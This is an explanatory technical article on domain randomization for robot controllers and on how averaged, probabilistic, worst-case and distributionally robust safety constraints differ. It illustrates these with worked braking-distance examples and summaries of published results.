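# Domain randomization and safety constraints: what training over many simulators guarantees on the real system

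## Safety constraints, simulators and randomized dynamics

Domain randomization trains a controller in simulation so that it will also work on a physical machine. Engineers seldom know the machine's exact mass, friction or reaction delay, so they train one controller on many simulators with different values instead of on a single simulator with their best guesses. The method comes from robotics, where the usual aim is to complete a task, such as pushing an object to a target or flying down a corridor. A robot must also stay within limits, for instance on how often it may bump into things, and success at the task is weak evidence that it does. The guarantee that training provides about such a limit depends first on how the limit is formulated.

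### A decision problem with a budget

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These transition probabilities are the system's dynamics. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the actions. Its discounted return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

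J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything random in a run, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise J(π).

Safety comes in as a second number at each step, the cost. Summing costs in the same way gives C(π), the expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process is then the problem

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

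where d is a budget fixed in advance. In the robot example that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give for this problem, collisions with obstacles are the cost and reaching a goal earns the reward. One could instead subtract a penalty for collisions from the reward, but then a fast enough policy could pay for its collisions with speed. The budget rules that trade out. Cost need not mean collisions, either. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, count harm to people, to the robot, to the objects it handles and to its surroundings as physical safety, and any of these can serve if somebody can put a number on it at every step.

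In a simple example, a wheeled robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a stop line. The state is its distance from the line and its speed, and the action is how hard to brake. The reward favours arriving early, which encourages the robot to brake late. The cost is the distance in metres by which the robot overshoots the line, measured once when it comes to rest, and the budget is d = 0.1 m. Discounting hardly matters over such a short run, so we set γ = 1. Full braking stops the robot in v²/(2fg) metres, where v is its speed, f is the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². At f = 0.4 this distance is 0.51 m, so the best policy brakes 0.41 m before the line and uses the whole budget.

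### Why the training happens in simulation

A real drone that learns to avoid walls by trial and error must first hit some, as Sadeghi and Levine (2016) point out in *CAD2RL*, and a single collision can destroy it. Crashes in simulation damage no hardware, and simulated data is plentiful. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

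The simulator is always somewhat wrong. It can have wrong values for quantities it models, such as mass or friction, or it can leave effects out. Aljalbout and colleagues list omitted effects such as parts that bend under load, battery voltage that sags when the motors draw current, motors that respond late, and wear. They also distinguish two sim-to-real gaps that people often treat as one. The first is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The second is the difference in return when the same policy runs in both, which can be small even when the first is large if the policy is robust to the simulator's errors.

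For a constraint, the corresponding difference in cost is what matters, and optimization makes a violation more likely. A policy that maximizes reward within a budget tends to leave no slack. The braking robot above, for example, needs 0.58 m to stop if the real floor has f = 0.35 instead of 0.4. It overshoots by 0.17 m, well over the limit, because of a friction error that most engineers would consider minor. A learned policy may also exploit flaws in the simulator to reach results that the real machine cannot reproduce. Randomization does not remove the problem. When As and colleagues trained policies with domain randomization for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the policies stayed within the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it on both real machines.

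### How domain randomization works

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The details in the steps below come from that paper.

1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary, together written ξ. Peng and colleagues varied 95 of them, among them the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck, the height of the table, the sensor noise and the time between actions.
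2. Choose a range for each parameter and a way of drawing values from it. Together these choices make up the training distribution μ, and the values that μ can produce are the randomization range. Each part of the arm could weigh anything from a quarter to four times its default mass, and the puck's friction ran from 0.1 to 5.
3. At the start of each episode, meaning one simulated attempt at the task, draw a fresh ξ from μ and run the current policy in the simulator with those values. The policy does not receive ξ as an input.
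4. Pool the recorded episodes, update the one policy on all of them, and go back to step 3. The arm's policy took about 100 million simulated samples, or eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

Training produces a policy π that approximately maximizes the average of J(π, ξ), the return in the simulator with parameters ξ, over draws of ξ from μ. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, that this outer average is the only change to the ordinary objective.

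The choice of μ matters a lot, and it depends considerably on practical convenience. Muratore and colleagues advise starting with few parameters, because the work of estimating the average grows exponentially with their number. Very small masses can make the simulation numerically unstable, which is a reason to exclude them from the range even if the real robot is light. Drawing ξ once per episode is the most common practice, though they note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing ξ at every step also causes problems, because if the sizes of stacked cubes change during an episode, the cubes either separate or overlap.

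Domain randomization is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to work by Nick Jakobi and others in 1995, who added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors in what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Current work on the method began with randomized images. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone controller entirely in synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, then used it to fly a real drone through corridors, with some collisions. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) stated the method's underlying hypothesis that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. Their object detector, trained only on crude rendered images, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

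Peng and colleagues extended domain randomization from appearance to physics, the kind of randomization that matters for the constraints discussed here. On the real arm, a simple policy trained without randomization failed in all ten trials, while the same kind of policy trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of twelve trials. The results also depended on which parameters ξ included. Their best policy, which also had a memory of past observations, succeeded in 89% of trials, but in only 29% when they held the time between actions fixed in training.

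Nearly a decade later, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls the method the dominant remedy for the mismatch between simulation and reality. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) used it to damp vibration in a model of a car's powertrain, where play between the gears makes the parts knock together. In each training episode they drew six physical parameters (two masses, three damping coefficients and the amount of play) from within 50% of their nominal values. The learned policy adds a correction to a conventional controller, and it ran on a physical test bench with no further tuning. In one of the two bench tests, the tracking error was 0.23 with the learned policy, 0.26 with the conventional controller alone and 0.74 with no control.

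In the same test, a policy trained by randomization alone, with no conventional controller underneath, scored 0.40, worse than the conventional design. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that the cause was friction in the actuator and nonlinear springs, which the training simulator did not include. They say their own method is also vulnerable to unanticipated effects. Both this experiment and the puck experiment measured task performance without setting a cost budget.

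### Three ways to extend a constraint to many simulators

Each simulator gives its own cost C(π, ξ), so the constraint C(π) ≤ d, which has one meaning with a single simulator, depends on how the costs are combined when there are many. The literature describes three main ways to combine them.

- **On average:** the mean of C(π, ξ) over draws from μ is at most d. This is the averaged constraint, and it is the form that As and colleagues write down as the natural extension of domain randomization.
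- **In every simulator:** C(π, ξ) ≤ d for each ξ in the randomization range. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, impose this kind of requirement, with the worst-case cost over a whole set of possible dynamics held within the budget.
- **With a stated probability:** a ξ drawn from μ satisfies C(π, ξ) ≤ d with probability at least 1 − ε, for a chosen risk ε. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, work with this form, and call the probability of missing the stated level the violation risk.

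These requirements lead to different behaviour. Suppose the braking robot's floor has friction 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The stopping distances are then 1.02, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.25 m. The table gives the latest braking point that each requirement permits and the resulting overshoot on each floor.

| Requirement (d = 0.1 m) | Brakes before the line at | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.6 and 0.8 | Average overshoot |
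|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 75% | 0.41 m | 0.61 m | 0.10 m | 0 | 0.18 m |
| On average | 0.62 m | 0.40 m | 0 | 0 | 0.10 m |
| In every simulator | 0.92 m | 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0.02 m |

The policy that satisfies the averaged constraint overshoots by four times the budget on the slippery floor, which the average allows because the policy doesn't overshoot on the other three floors. The 75% requirement is even looser in this case, because it ignores one floor in four and puts no limit on the overshoot there. A 90% requirement would be stricter than the averaged one. Each floor has a probability of one quarter, so all four would have to pass and the robot would have to brake at 0.92 m. Either the averaged or the probabilistic requirement can therefore be the stricter one, depending on ε and on how severe the violations are. Only the requirement that every simulator satisfy the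 constraint implies the other two.

The average takes little extra computation because the pooled episodes of step 4 already estimate it, and any existing method for constrained problems can use it. The worst case gives the strongest guarantee. Russel and colleagues want assurance that cost will stay within budget once the system is in use, and they object that domain randomization offers no guarantees. Their guarantee holds only if the real dynamics belong to the set, but the set need not come from a simulator. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as all the transition probabilities that remain plausible given, for example, a historical dataset.

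A policy that has to be safe in every environment is cautious in all of them. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a drone that could take a short route past obstacles in light wind but makes a long detour every day, because its policy must also be safe in strong wind. They propose accepting a small, stated risk instead. Because they estimate this risk from a finite sample of environments, the bound on it also holds only with some probability, and the full guarantee is "with high confidence, the risk is at most ε".

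All three requirements refer to μ or its range, and none involves the real dynamics, written p*. If the real floor has f = 0.15, which is outside the range, even the strictest requirement does not cover it.

### Randomness within a system and uncertainty about which system it is

The problem involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness within a single system, where the same action in the same state can lead to different next states because a gust arrives or a wheel slips. The second, commonly called *epistemic uncertainty*, is not knowing which system one has. For example, the floor has some definite friction, but the engineer doesn't know it. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), on constrained problems for robot swarms, explicitly warns against confusing uncertainty in a model's parameters with the randomness in an action's outcome.

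Domain randomization makes it easy to confuse uncertainty about a system's fixed properties with variation from step to step, because the simulator draws both from a random number generator. Peng and colleagues included both in their puck experiment. They drew masses and friction once per episode and held them fixed, as properties of that particular robot and table, while sensor noise and the exact time between actions changed at every step.

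The meaning of the average depends on whether the floor changes between runs or stays the same. If the floor changed at random between runs, in the proportions of μ, the robot that brakes at 0.62 m would overshoot by an average of 0.10 m over a month of work, and the constraint would hold in the ordinary sense. If the robot works in one warehouse with a smooth floor of f = 0.2, it overshoots by 0.40 m on every run, so its average is also 0.40 m. The training calculation is the same in both cases. For a manufacturer with thousands of robots on floors that follow μ, the average describes the fleet, but a robot on a floor with f = 0.2 still overshoots by 0.40 m every time. For a single robot, μ describes what the engineer believes, which is the Bayesian reading that Muratore and colleagues give it. The robot may never meet a budget that is met on average over those beliefs.

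Observation can reduce uncertainty about the system but not randomness within it. A robot can learn a good deal about the friction of a uniform floor by braking once, but it cannot learn when the next gust of wind will come by watching earlier ones.

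## What an averaged constraint guarantees

Accounts of domain randomization often treat coverage as enough. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a policy will be able to perform in the real system if the randomization range includes that system's parameters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes a weaker claim: randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the variations used in training, but it does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. The stronger claim implies that training over many simulators already protects against an unfavourable one, so that domain randomization would be distributional robustness under another name. For a safety budget, arithmetic can settle how far this is true, because the averaged constraint is a single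 inequality:

E_μ[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d

Here E_μ is the average over draws of ξ from μ.

### An ambiguity set with one member

Distributionally robust optimization looks for the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in a given set, called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Distributionally robust optimization combines two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes a known distribution and optimizes the average under it. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and plans for the worst parameter value in a set, which can make it too cautious to be useful.

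Written as a safety constraint, the distributionally robust requirement is

max over ν in U of E_ν[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d

where U is the ambiguity set and ν is any distribution in it. If U contains only μ, the maximum has nothing to choose between and the requirement becomes the averaged constraint. Domain randomization is therefore a distributionally robust problem in the same trivial sense in which any average is one. Adding more simulators does not change this. A wide μ is still a single distribution, and the constraint offers no protection in case μ has the proportions wrong.

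Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, chose this kind of average, which they called soft-robust, to avoid the caution of worst-case planning. In their example, worst-case planning leads someone to take a safe teaching job instead of founding a company. Averaging over a fixed distribution of possible models takes the good cases into account as well. That is reasonable for income, but a safety budget is meant to prevent good outcomes in some models from offsetting bad outcomes in others.

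Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe domain randomization as risk-neutral towards model uncertainty, meaning that a guaranteed cost of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10 count as equally bad. They acknowledge that the method works well in practice but object that it lacks robustness guarantees. The powertrain controller that Yonezawa and colleagues built in 2026 still maximizes the average return over its family of simulators.

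Derman and colleagues show that their soft-robust average equals the return in a single ordinary decision problem whose transition probabilities are averaged over all the models. This result depends on their assumption that the transition probabilities are drawn separately for each state. Domain randomization usually keeps ξ fixed for a whole episode, so the equivalence no longer holds. The difference affects the permitted speed in the braking example below.

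### Bounds that follow from the average

If cost is never negative, a limit of d on the average cost over μ still limits the fraction of simulators with a high cost. Suppose that a fraction q of the simulators have a cost of at least kd, where k > 1. They contribute at least q·kd to the average. Since the average is at most d, q is at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality. For example, at most half of the simulators can have a cost of 2d or more, and at most a tenth can have 10d or more.

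With N equally likely simulators, each contributes 1/N of its cost to the average, so none can have a cost above Nd, where d is the budget. With four floors and a budget of 0.1 m, the bound is 0.40 m, which is how far the robot that braked 0.62 m before the stop line overshot on the slippery floor. An engineer who knows only that the averaged constraint holds has to allow for a cost as high as Nd in any one simulator.

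The same reasoning covers deployment under different proportions. Let ν be the distribution of floors that the robots meet in use, and suppose that no floor is more than κ times as common under ν as under μ. Written with the density ratio dν/dμ, which states how much more common each ξ has become, the bound is

E_ν[C] = E_μ[(dν/dμ) · C] ≤ κ · E_μ[C] ≤ κd

If training assumed that a quarter of a manufacturer's customers have the slippery floor, but half of them do, then κ = 2 and the average overshoot in the field is at most 0.20 m. In the example it is exactly 0.20 m.

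This inequality is the strongest argument for calling domain randomization implicitly robust. A policy that meets the averaged constraint with budget d also meets a distributionally robust constraint with budget κd, against every ν with density ratio up to κ. An engineer who wants to keep to d under all those distributions can train with the smaller budget d/κ, although the braking example will show that this can be an inefficient way to get protection.

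None of these bounds holds if costs can be negative. Suppose the engineer measures the signed distance from the stop line, so that stopping 0.2 m short counts as −0.2. Stopping short on the grippy floors then offsets overshooting on the slippery one. The robot can start braking as late as 0.43 m before the line and still meet the average limit of 0.1 m, but at f = 0.2 it overshoots by 0.59 m, which exceeds the Nd limit of 0.40 m. Averaging a signed safety margin therefore removes the little protection that averaging a one-sided cost provides, even though the signed margin may look more informative.

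For a single robot on a single floor, ν puts all its probability on one value of ξ. With N equally likely simulators, κ = N and the bound is again Nd. When μ is spread over a continuous range, any single value has probability zero under μ, so κ is infinite and the averaged constraint alone guarantees nothing about the engineer's one system.

Suppose training friction is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, and a robot's wheels judder badly on floors with friction between 0.500 and 0.504. That band holds 1% of the probability, so the policy could incur a cost of 100d there and zero elsewhere and still satisfy the constraint. In a band half as wide, the cost could be twice as high. Someone who tests the policy on 100 randomly drawn simulators has a 37% chance of missing the 1% band. Testing on N sampled simulators does not restore the Nd bound either, because that bound applies only to the sampled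 friction values, not to those in between.

### Braking on floors inside the range

Costs in physical systems often vary more smoothly than this, so the next example has no hidden spike. A faster vehicle must be able to stop within 10 m when something steps in front of it. The policy chooses only the speed v. The reward is v, the cost is the stopping distance v²/(2fg), and the budget is d = 10 m. In training, friction f is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8.

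An engineer who trains on one simulator with the middle value f = 0.6 gets

v² = 2 × 0.6 × 9.81 × 10, so v = 10.85 m/s

For the averaged constraint, what matters is the average of 1/f, because the stopping distance is proportional to it. Over this range that average is ln(2)/0.4 = 1.733, slightly more than 1/0.6 = 1.667. The permitted speed is therefore

v² = 2 × 9.81 × 10 / 1.733, so v = 10.64 m/s

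Randomization has made the vehicle 2% slower because 1/f is convex, so slippery floors lengthen the stop by more than grippy floors shorten it. If the constrained quantity were linear in f, its average over the range would equal its value at the midpoint, and randomizing would not have changed the speed.

On a floor with f = 0.4, the policy trained on the average needs 14.4 m to stop. That floor is within the randomization range, and training included floors arbitrarily close to it. The policy exceeds the 10 m limit wherever f is below 0.577, which is 44% of the range. So a policy can violate the constraint on the real system even when the randomization range covers the real parameters. The bounds from the previous subsection all hold in this example but are loose. For example, Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 83% on the share of floors that need 12 m or more, while the true share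 is 20%.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may be too cautious on the nominal robot because it favours actions that are safe over the whole range. That can happen, but the averaged objective does not require it. In the braking example, the policy gives up almost no speed and is barely safer.

The example also shows why it matters how often friction changes. If the simulator redrew f every few milliseconds, the variation would average out within a single stop and the vehicle would decelerate as if f were 0.6 throughout. The averaged constraint would then permit about 10.85 m/s, the speed from the single simulator, and slippery floors would have almost no effect on training. Keeping f fixed within each episode avoids this but assumes that the real floor stays the same. *Robust Control under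 Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback to that assumption in finance. Its policies, trained on market parameters that stayed fixed along each simulated path, gradually committed to an estimate of those parameters and adjusted slowly when the market changed.

All of this assumes that training finds a policy that does well on average, and it may not. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah while scaling its friction by factors from 0.1 to 0.9 and its body mass by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Tested over the same ranges, the randomized policy earned an average reward of 3,864, while a policy trained without randomization earned 5,659. The randomized policy had learned to run well at low friction and did much worse elsewhere. When they changed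 the friction range to 0.5–1.5, randomization gave the most robust policy of those they compared.

A policy that maximized the average over the range could not score lower on that average than a policy trained without randomization. The randomized policy did score lower, so the search must have stopped at a poor solution. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimization difficulties were part of the cause. They also suggest that the averaged objective is to blame because it can trade some parameters off against others, which is true but does not explain this result. Training a policy to satisfy a constraint likewise does not prove that the constraint holds, so E_μ[C] ≤ d has to be checked on fresh draws from μ before any of the bounds apply.

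### From the average to the worst case

An engineer who finds the average too weak can enlarge the ambiguity set step by step. The first enlargement uses the density ratio directly. Let U contain every ν in which no value of ξ is more than 1/α times as common as under μ. To make the average cost as high as possible, an adversary with this freedom gives the maximum weight 1/α to the worst fraction α of simulators and no weight to the rest. The result is the average over that worst fraction, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

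CVaR_α(C) = max of E_ν[C] over all ν with dν/dμ ≤ 1/α

It has a second form that is easier to compute:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E_μ[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

The best t is the cost that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum over the range, ignoring values with probability zero under μ.

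For the vehicle, the worst tenth of floors has f between 0.40 and 0.44. The average of 1/f over that band is 2.383, so a CVaR budget of 10 m permits 9.07 m/s. Training with the averaged constraint and the reduced budget d/κ, with κ = 10, protects against the same set of distributions, but it requires an average stopping distance of 1 m, which permits only 3.4 m/s. The general bound must hold even if all the cost falls in the worst tenth, whereas CVaR uses the actual distribution of costs.

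CVaR belongs to a larger family. A coherent risk measure is a rule for summarizing an uncertain cost that satisfies four conditions:

- a cost that is never lower gets a summary that is never lower;
- adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the summary;
- doubling the cost doubles the summary, and likewise for any other positive factor;
- the summary of a blend of two costs is no higher than the same blend of their summaries.

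Kuhn and colleagues describe the general result that, under a mild continuity condition, such measures are worst-case averages over some set of distributions. Queeney and Benosman use it to prove that applying a coherent risk measure to model uncertainty solves a distributionally robust problem, with adversarial reweightings of μ in both the objective and the constraint. Their theorem also covers domain randomization, because the plain average is a coherent risk measure whose set contains only μ. They apply the risk measure at every time step, assuming that the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, whereas the CVaR calculated above applies once to the cost of a whole episode.

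A second way to enlarge the set limits the total amount of reweighting. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(ν, μ) is the average, under ν, of the logarithm of the density ratio dν/dμ. It is zero when ν equals μ and grows as ν concentrates on fewer simulators. The Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r contains every ν with KL(ν, μ) ≤ r. To find the worst average cost in the ball, one can start from a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove. It implies that, for any bounded function h of ξ,

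E_ν[h] ≤ log E_μ[exp(h)] + KL(ν, μ)

Setting h = C/η for a positive number η, and multiplying through by η, gives a bound that holds for every ν in the ball:

E_ν[C] ≤ η · log E_μ[exp(C/η)] + η · r

The bound equals the exact worst case when η minimizes the right-hand side. The exponential makes high costs dominate, especially when η is small, and a large r leads to a small minimizing η.

With r = ln(10) ≈ 2.30, the ball contains every distribution with density ratio up to 10, and some others that put even more weight on a few very slippery floors. The constraint is therefore a little stricter than CVaR over the worst tenth, and permits 9.01 m/s. As r grows, the worst case approaches the maximum over the range. With N equally likely simulators, it reaches that maximum at r = ln(N), the divergence of a distribution that puts all its weight on one simulator.

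The strictest requirement is that the vehicle stop within 10 m on every floor in the range. Under this requirement, the vehicle can travel at up to 8.86 m/s, the maximum speed for f = 0.4.

| Constraint, with d = 10 m | Permitted speed | Average stopping distance | Stopping distance at f = 0.4 | Share of floors over 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator, f = 0.6 | 10.85 m/s | 10.4 m | 15.0 m | 50% |
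| Average over μ | 10.64 m/s | 10.0 m | 14.4 m | 44% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 9.07 m/s | 7.3 m | 10.5 m | 5% |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, r = ln(10) | 9.01 m/s | 7.2 m | 10.4 m | 4% |
| Worst case over the range | 8.86 m/s | 6.9 m | 10.0 m | 0% |

Moving from the average to CVaR reduces speed by 15%, and moving to the worst case reduces it by only another 2%. The second reduction is small because the stopping distance changes gradually with friction, so the worst tenth of floors are all nearly as bad as the worst one. With the narrow band of juddering floors described earlier, the gap between CVaR and the worst case could be very large. CVaR is still an average over the worst tenth, so a band with 1% of the probability can have a cost of up to 10d while the CVaR stays within the limit d.

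Plain domain randomization would produce the CVaR policy if μ were uniform between 0.40 and 0.44 instead of between 0.4 and 0.8, because the averaged constraint would then permit exactly 9.07 m/s. Derman and colleagues make the general point that putting more of the distribution's weight on pessimistic models makes the soft-robust policy more robust. This works for braking because we know in advance that slippery floors are the dangerous ones, but the dangerous parameters often depend on the policy. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot walking east in a wind that may come from the north or the south. A robot that has learned to lean against a north wind is most at risk from a south wind, and retraining it on south winds reverses the problem, so favouring one wind direction in training doesn't work. Algorithms that optimize CVaR or the worst case avoid this difficulty by reselecting the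 unfavourable simulators as the policy changes.

### Distributions that reach outside the range

Every constraint in the table reweights μ, so none can add conditions that have zero probability under μ. If μ gives zero probability to friction below 0.4, so does every reweighted distribution, because zero times any density ratio is zero. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a defect of Kullback-Leibler balls, which therefore leave out many relevant distributions. However large the radius r is, no distribution in the ball includes a floor with f = 0.39, and the strictest constraint the ball can express is the worst case over the range μ covers.

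Some other measures of difference do let probability move outside the range. One is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 lets an adversary move 5% of the probability anywhere, unless the user allows only reweightings of μ. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature makes this restriction. Total variation ignores how far the probability moves, so moving 5% of it to a floor with f = 0.39 counts the same as moving it to a sheet of wet ice.

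The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability is moved. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. A Wasserstein ball around μ can therefore contain distributions that put some probability just outside the range and less further out. Increasing the radius again moves the constraint from the average towards the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero leaves only the reference distribution, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between two permitted parameter values gives classical robust optimization.

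The engineer still has to say which values are permitted. In the braking example, any positive radius lets an adversary move a tiny amount of probability to friction near zero, where the stopping distance grows without limit, so no speed would satisfy the constraint. Suppose the engineer rules out friction below 0.2 and chooses a radius of 0.02. The adversary's worst choice is then to move the most slippery 9% of floors to f = 0.2, and the permitted speed is 9.98 m/s.

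The Wasserstein constraint allows 9.98 m/s, which is faster than the CVaR constraint allows, even though the Wasserstein ball includes floors that CVaR ignores. At that speed the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop at f = 0.4 and 25.4 m at f = 0.2. The Wasserstein constraint limits the average over a mixture of floors in which very slippery ones are uncommon, so it doesn't protect a vehicle that is always on a very slippery floor. An ambiguity set can include floors outside the range without protecting each individual floor, and the reverse is also possible.

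The radius is also hard to choose. In statistics, the reference distribution usually comes from data, and the radius can shrink as the data accumulate, so the ball closes in on the true distribution. In domain randomization, the reference distribution is often a range that an engineer chose. Without measurements from the real system, the engineer cannot tell whether a radius of 0.02 is larger than necessary or far too small.

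The Wasserstein distance does supply something that the average alone could not: a bound for one fixed system on a continuous range. It requires an extra assumption, that cost changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameter. Then

E_ν[C] ≤ E_μ[C] + L · W(ν, μ)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. For the vehicle at 10.64 m/s, the stopping distance changes by at most 36 m per unit of friction within the range. A floor known to have f = 0.4 is at distance 0.2 from μ, because that is the average difference between 0.4 and a value drawn from μ. The bound is 10 + 36 × 0.2 = 17.2 m, and the true stopping distance is 14.4 m. The assumption rules out hidden spikes, and in simulation an engineer can at least look for evidence against it.

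As and colleagues prove a similar bound for the real dynamics p*. The cost on the real system is at most the averaged cost in simulation plus a term proportional to the average Wasserstein distance between the next states produced by the simulators and by the real system. Because this distance compares next states rather than parameter values, the bound applies even if no setting of ξ reproduces the real system. The proportionality factor is γL/(1 − γ), where L now limits how fast the expected future cost on the real system changes with the state. This equals 99L at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so small errors in each step can make the added term large. As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating L and the distance requires data from the real system, since both depend on p*.

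## The case for wide randomization and a policy with memory

Each braking policy in the previous section used one speed on every floor. A vehicle that has already braked a few times can do better, because it can estimate how slippery the floor is from its own deceleration. The best argument for plain domain randomization applies this idea to history-dependent policies, which choose actions from past observations as well as the current state. If such a policy trains on varied systems, it can learn to identify the one it is in and adapt, so it needs to be cautious only at first. Widening the training range then reduces performance only slightly and makes the range more likely to include the real system.

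Robotics experiments give this some support. In the puck experiment by Peng and colleagues, the policy with memory was the most successful. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. They found clear signs that, after training ended, the policy kept learning by updating this summary.

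### Braking on a floor the vehicle has identified

If the vehicle has found f through a few gentle stops, it can drive at the speed that needs exactly 10 m to stop, which is 8.86 m/s at f = 0.4 and 12.53 m/s at f = 0.8. Its average speed over the range is 10.80 m/s, which is faster than the single speed that the averaged constraint permits, and it never exceeds the 10 m limit.

| Policy | Average speed | Stopping distance at f = 0.4 | Stopping distance at f = 0.8 | Share of floors over 10 m |
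|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speed, averaged constraint | 10.64 m/s | 14.4 m | 7.2 m | 44% |
| One speed, worst case | 8.86 m/s | 10.0 m | 5.0 m | 0% |
| Floor known, limit on every floor | 10.80 m/s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m | 0% |
| Floor known, averaged constraint | 10.85 m/s | 6.7 m | 13.3 m | 50% |

The last row shows even a policy that knows the floor can break the limit on some floors if the constraint applies only to the average. An extra metre per second adds less stopping distance on a grippy floor, so the best policy drives at 18.1f m/s, which gains 0.05 m/s but breaks the limit on every floor with f above 0.6. Memory lets a policy satisfy the limit on every floor while giving up much less speed, but the designer still has to impose the constraint on each floor.

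### A bound on lost reward

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) formalize the argument about memory as theorems. They model training as a latent Markov decision process, which is a set of N Markov decision processes that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities. Each episode of H steps uses one of them, chosen at random, and the policy can only infer which one from what happens.

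They also assume that training succeeds completely. An idealized solver, the domain randomization oracle, returns the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over N equally likely simulators. The theorems concern how much this policy loses on the real system:

Gap(π) = J*(p*) − J(π, p*)

Here J(π, p*) is the undiscounted return of π under the real dynamics, and J*(p*) is the highest return any policy could achieve under them. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two returns is at most H.

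Two assumptions matter most for safety. The real system must be one of the N simulators, and in each simulator some policy must be able to get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Up to constant factors, the results are:

- **Well-separated simulators.** Suppose that for any two simulators there is a state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in total. The gap is then at most D·N³·log(NH)·log²(SNH/δ)/δ⁴, where S is the number of states. It grows only as log³H.
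- **Simulators that may be almost alike.** The gap is at most D·√(N³H·log(NH)), which is roughly √H.
- **No limit on travel time between states.** The gap can be of order H, so the policy can lose nearly everything.

The √H rate is the best possible in general, because Chen and colleagues construct a set of simulators for which every history-dependent policy has a gap of at least order √(DNH) in one of them. The result is still strong, because the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, even though the policy is trained without data from the real system.

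The bounds are much less informative for short tasks. If the constant factor in the √H bound is 1, with ten simulators and D = 10, the bound is smaller than H only when H exceeds about 1.7 million steps. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes about nine hours to complete that many steps. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) attributes the steep growth with N partly to uniform randomization ignoring data from the real system.

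For a continuous range, the probability of drawing the real system exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's return varies smoothly near the real system, and they divide by the probability that a draw lands close to it. Doubling the width of each of ten independent uniform ranges makes that probability about a thousand times smaller. The theoretical guarantee therefore weakens as the ranges widen, even when the policy has memory.

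### How the proof works

No policy has a higher average return than the oracle's, but nobody knows what the oracle's policy does step by step, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a simpler policy that they can analyse. Suppose this base policy has a gap of at most G in every simulator. Its average gap is then at most G, and so is that of the oracle's policy, because its average return is at least as high. No gap can be negative, so the oracle's policy has a gap of at most NG in any one simulator, by the same arithmetic that gave the bound of Nd on cost in the previous section.

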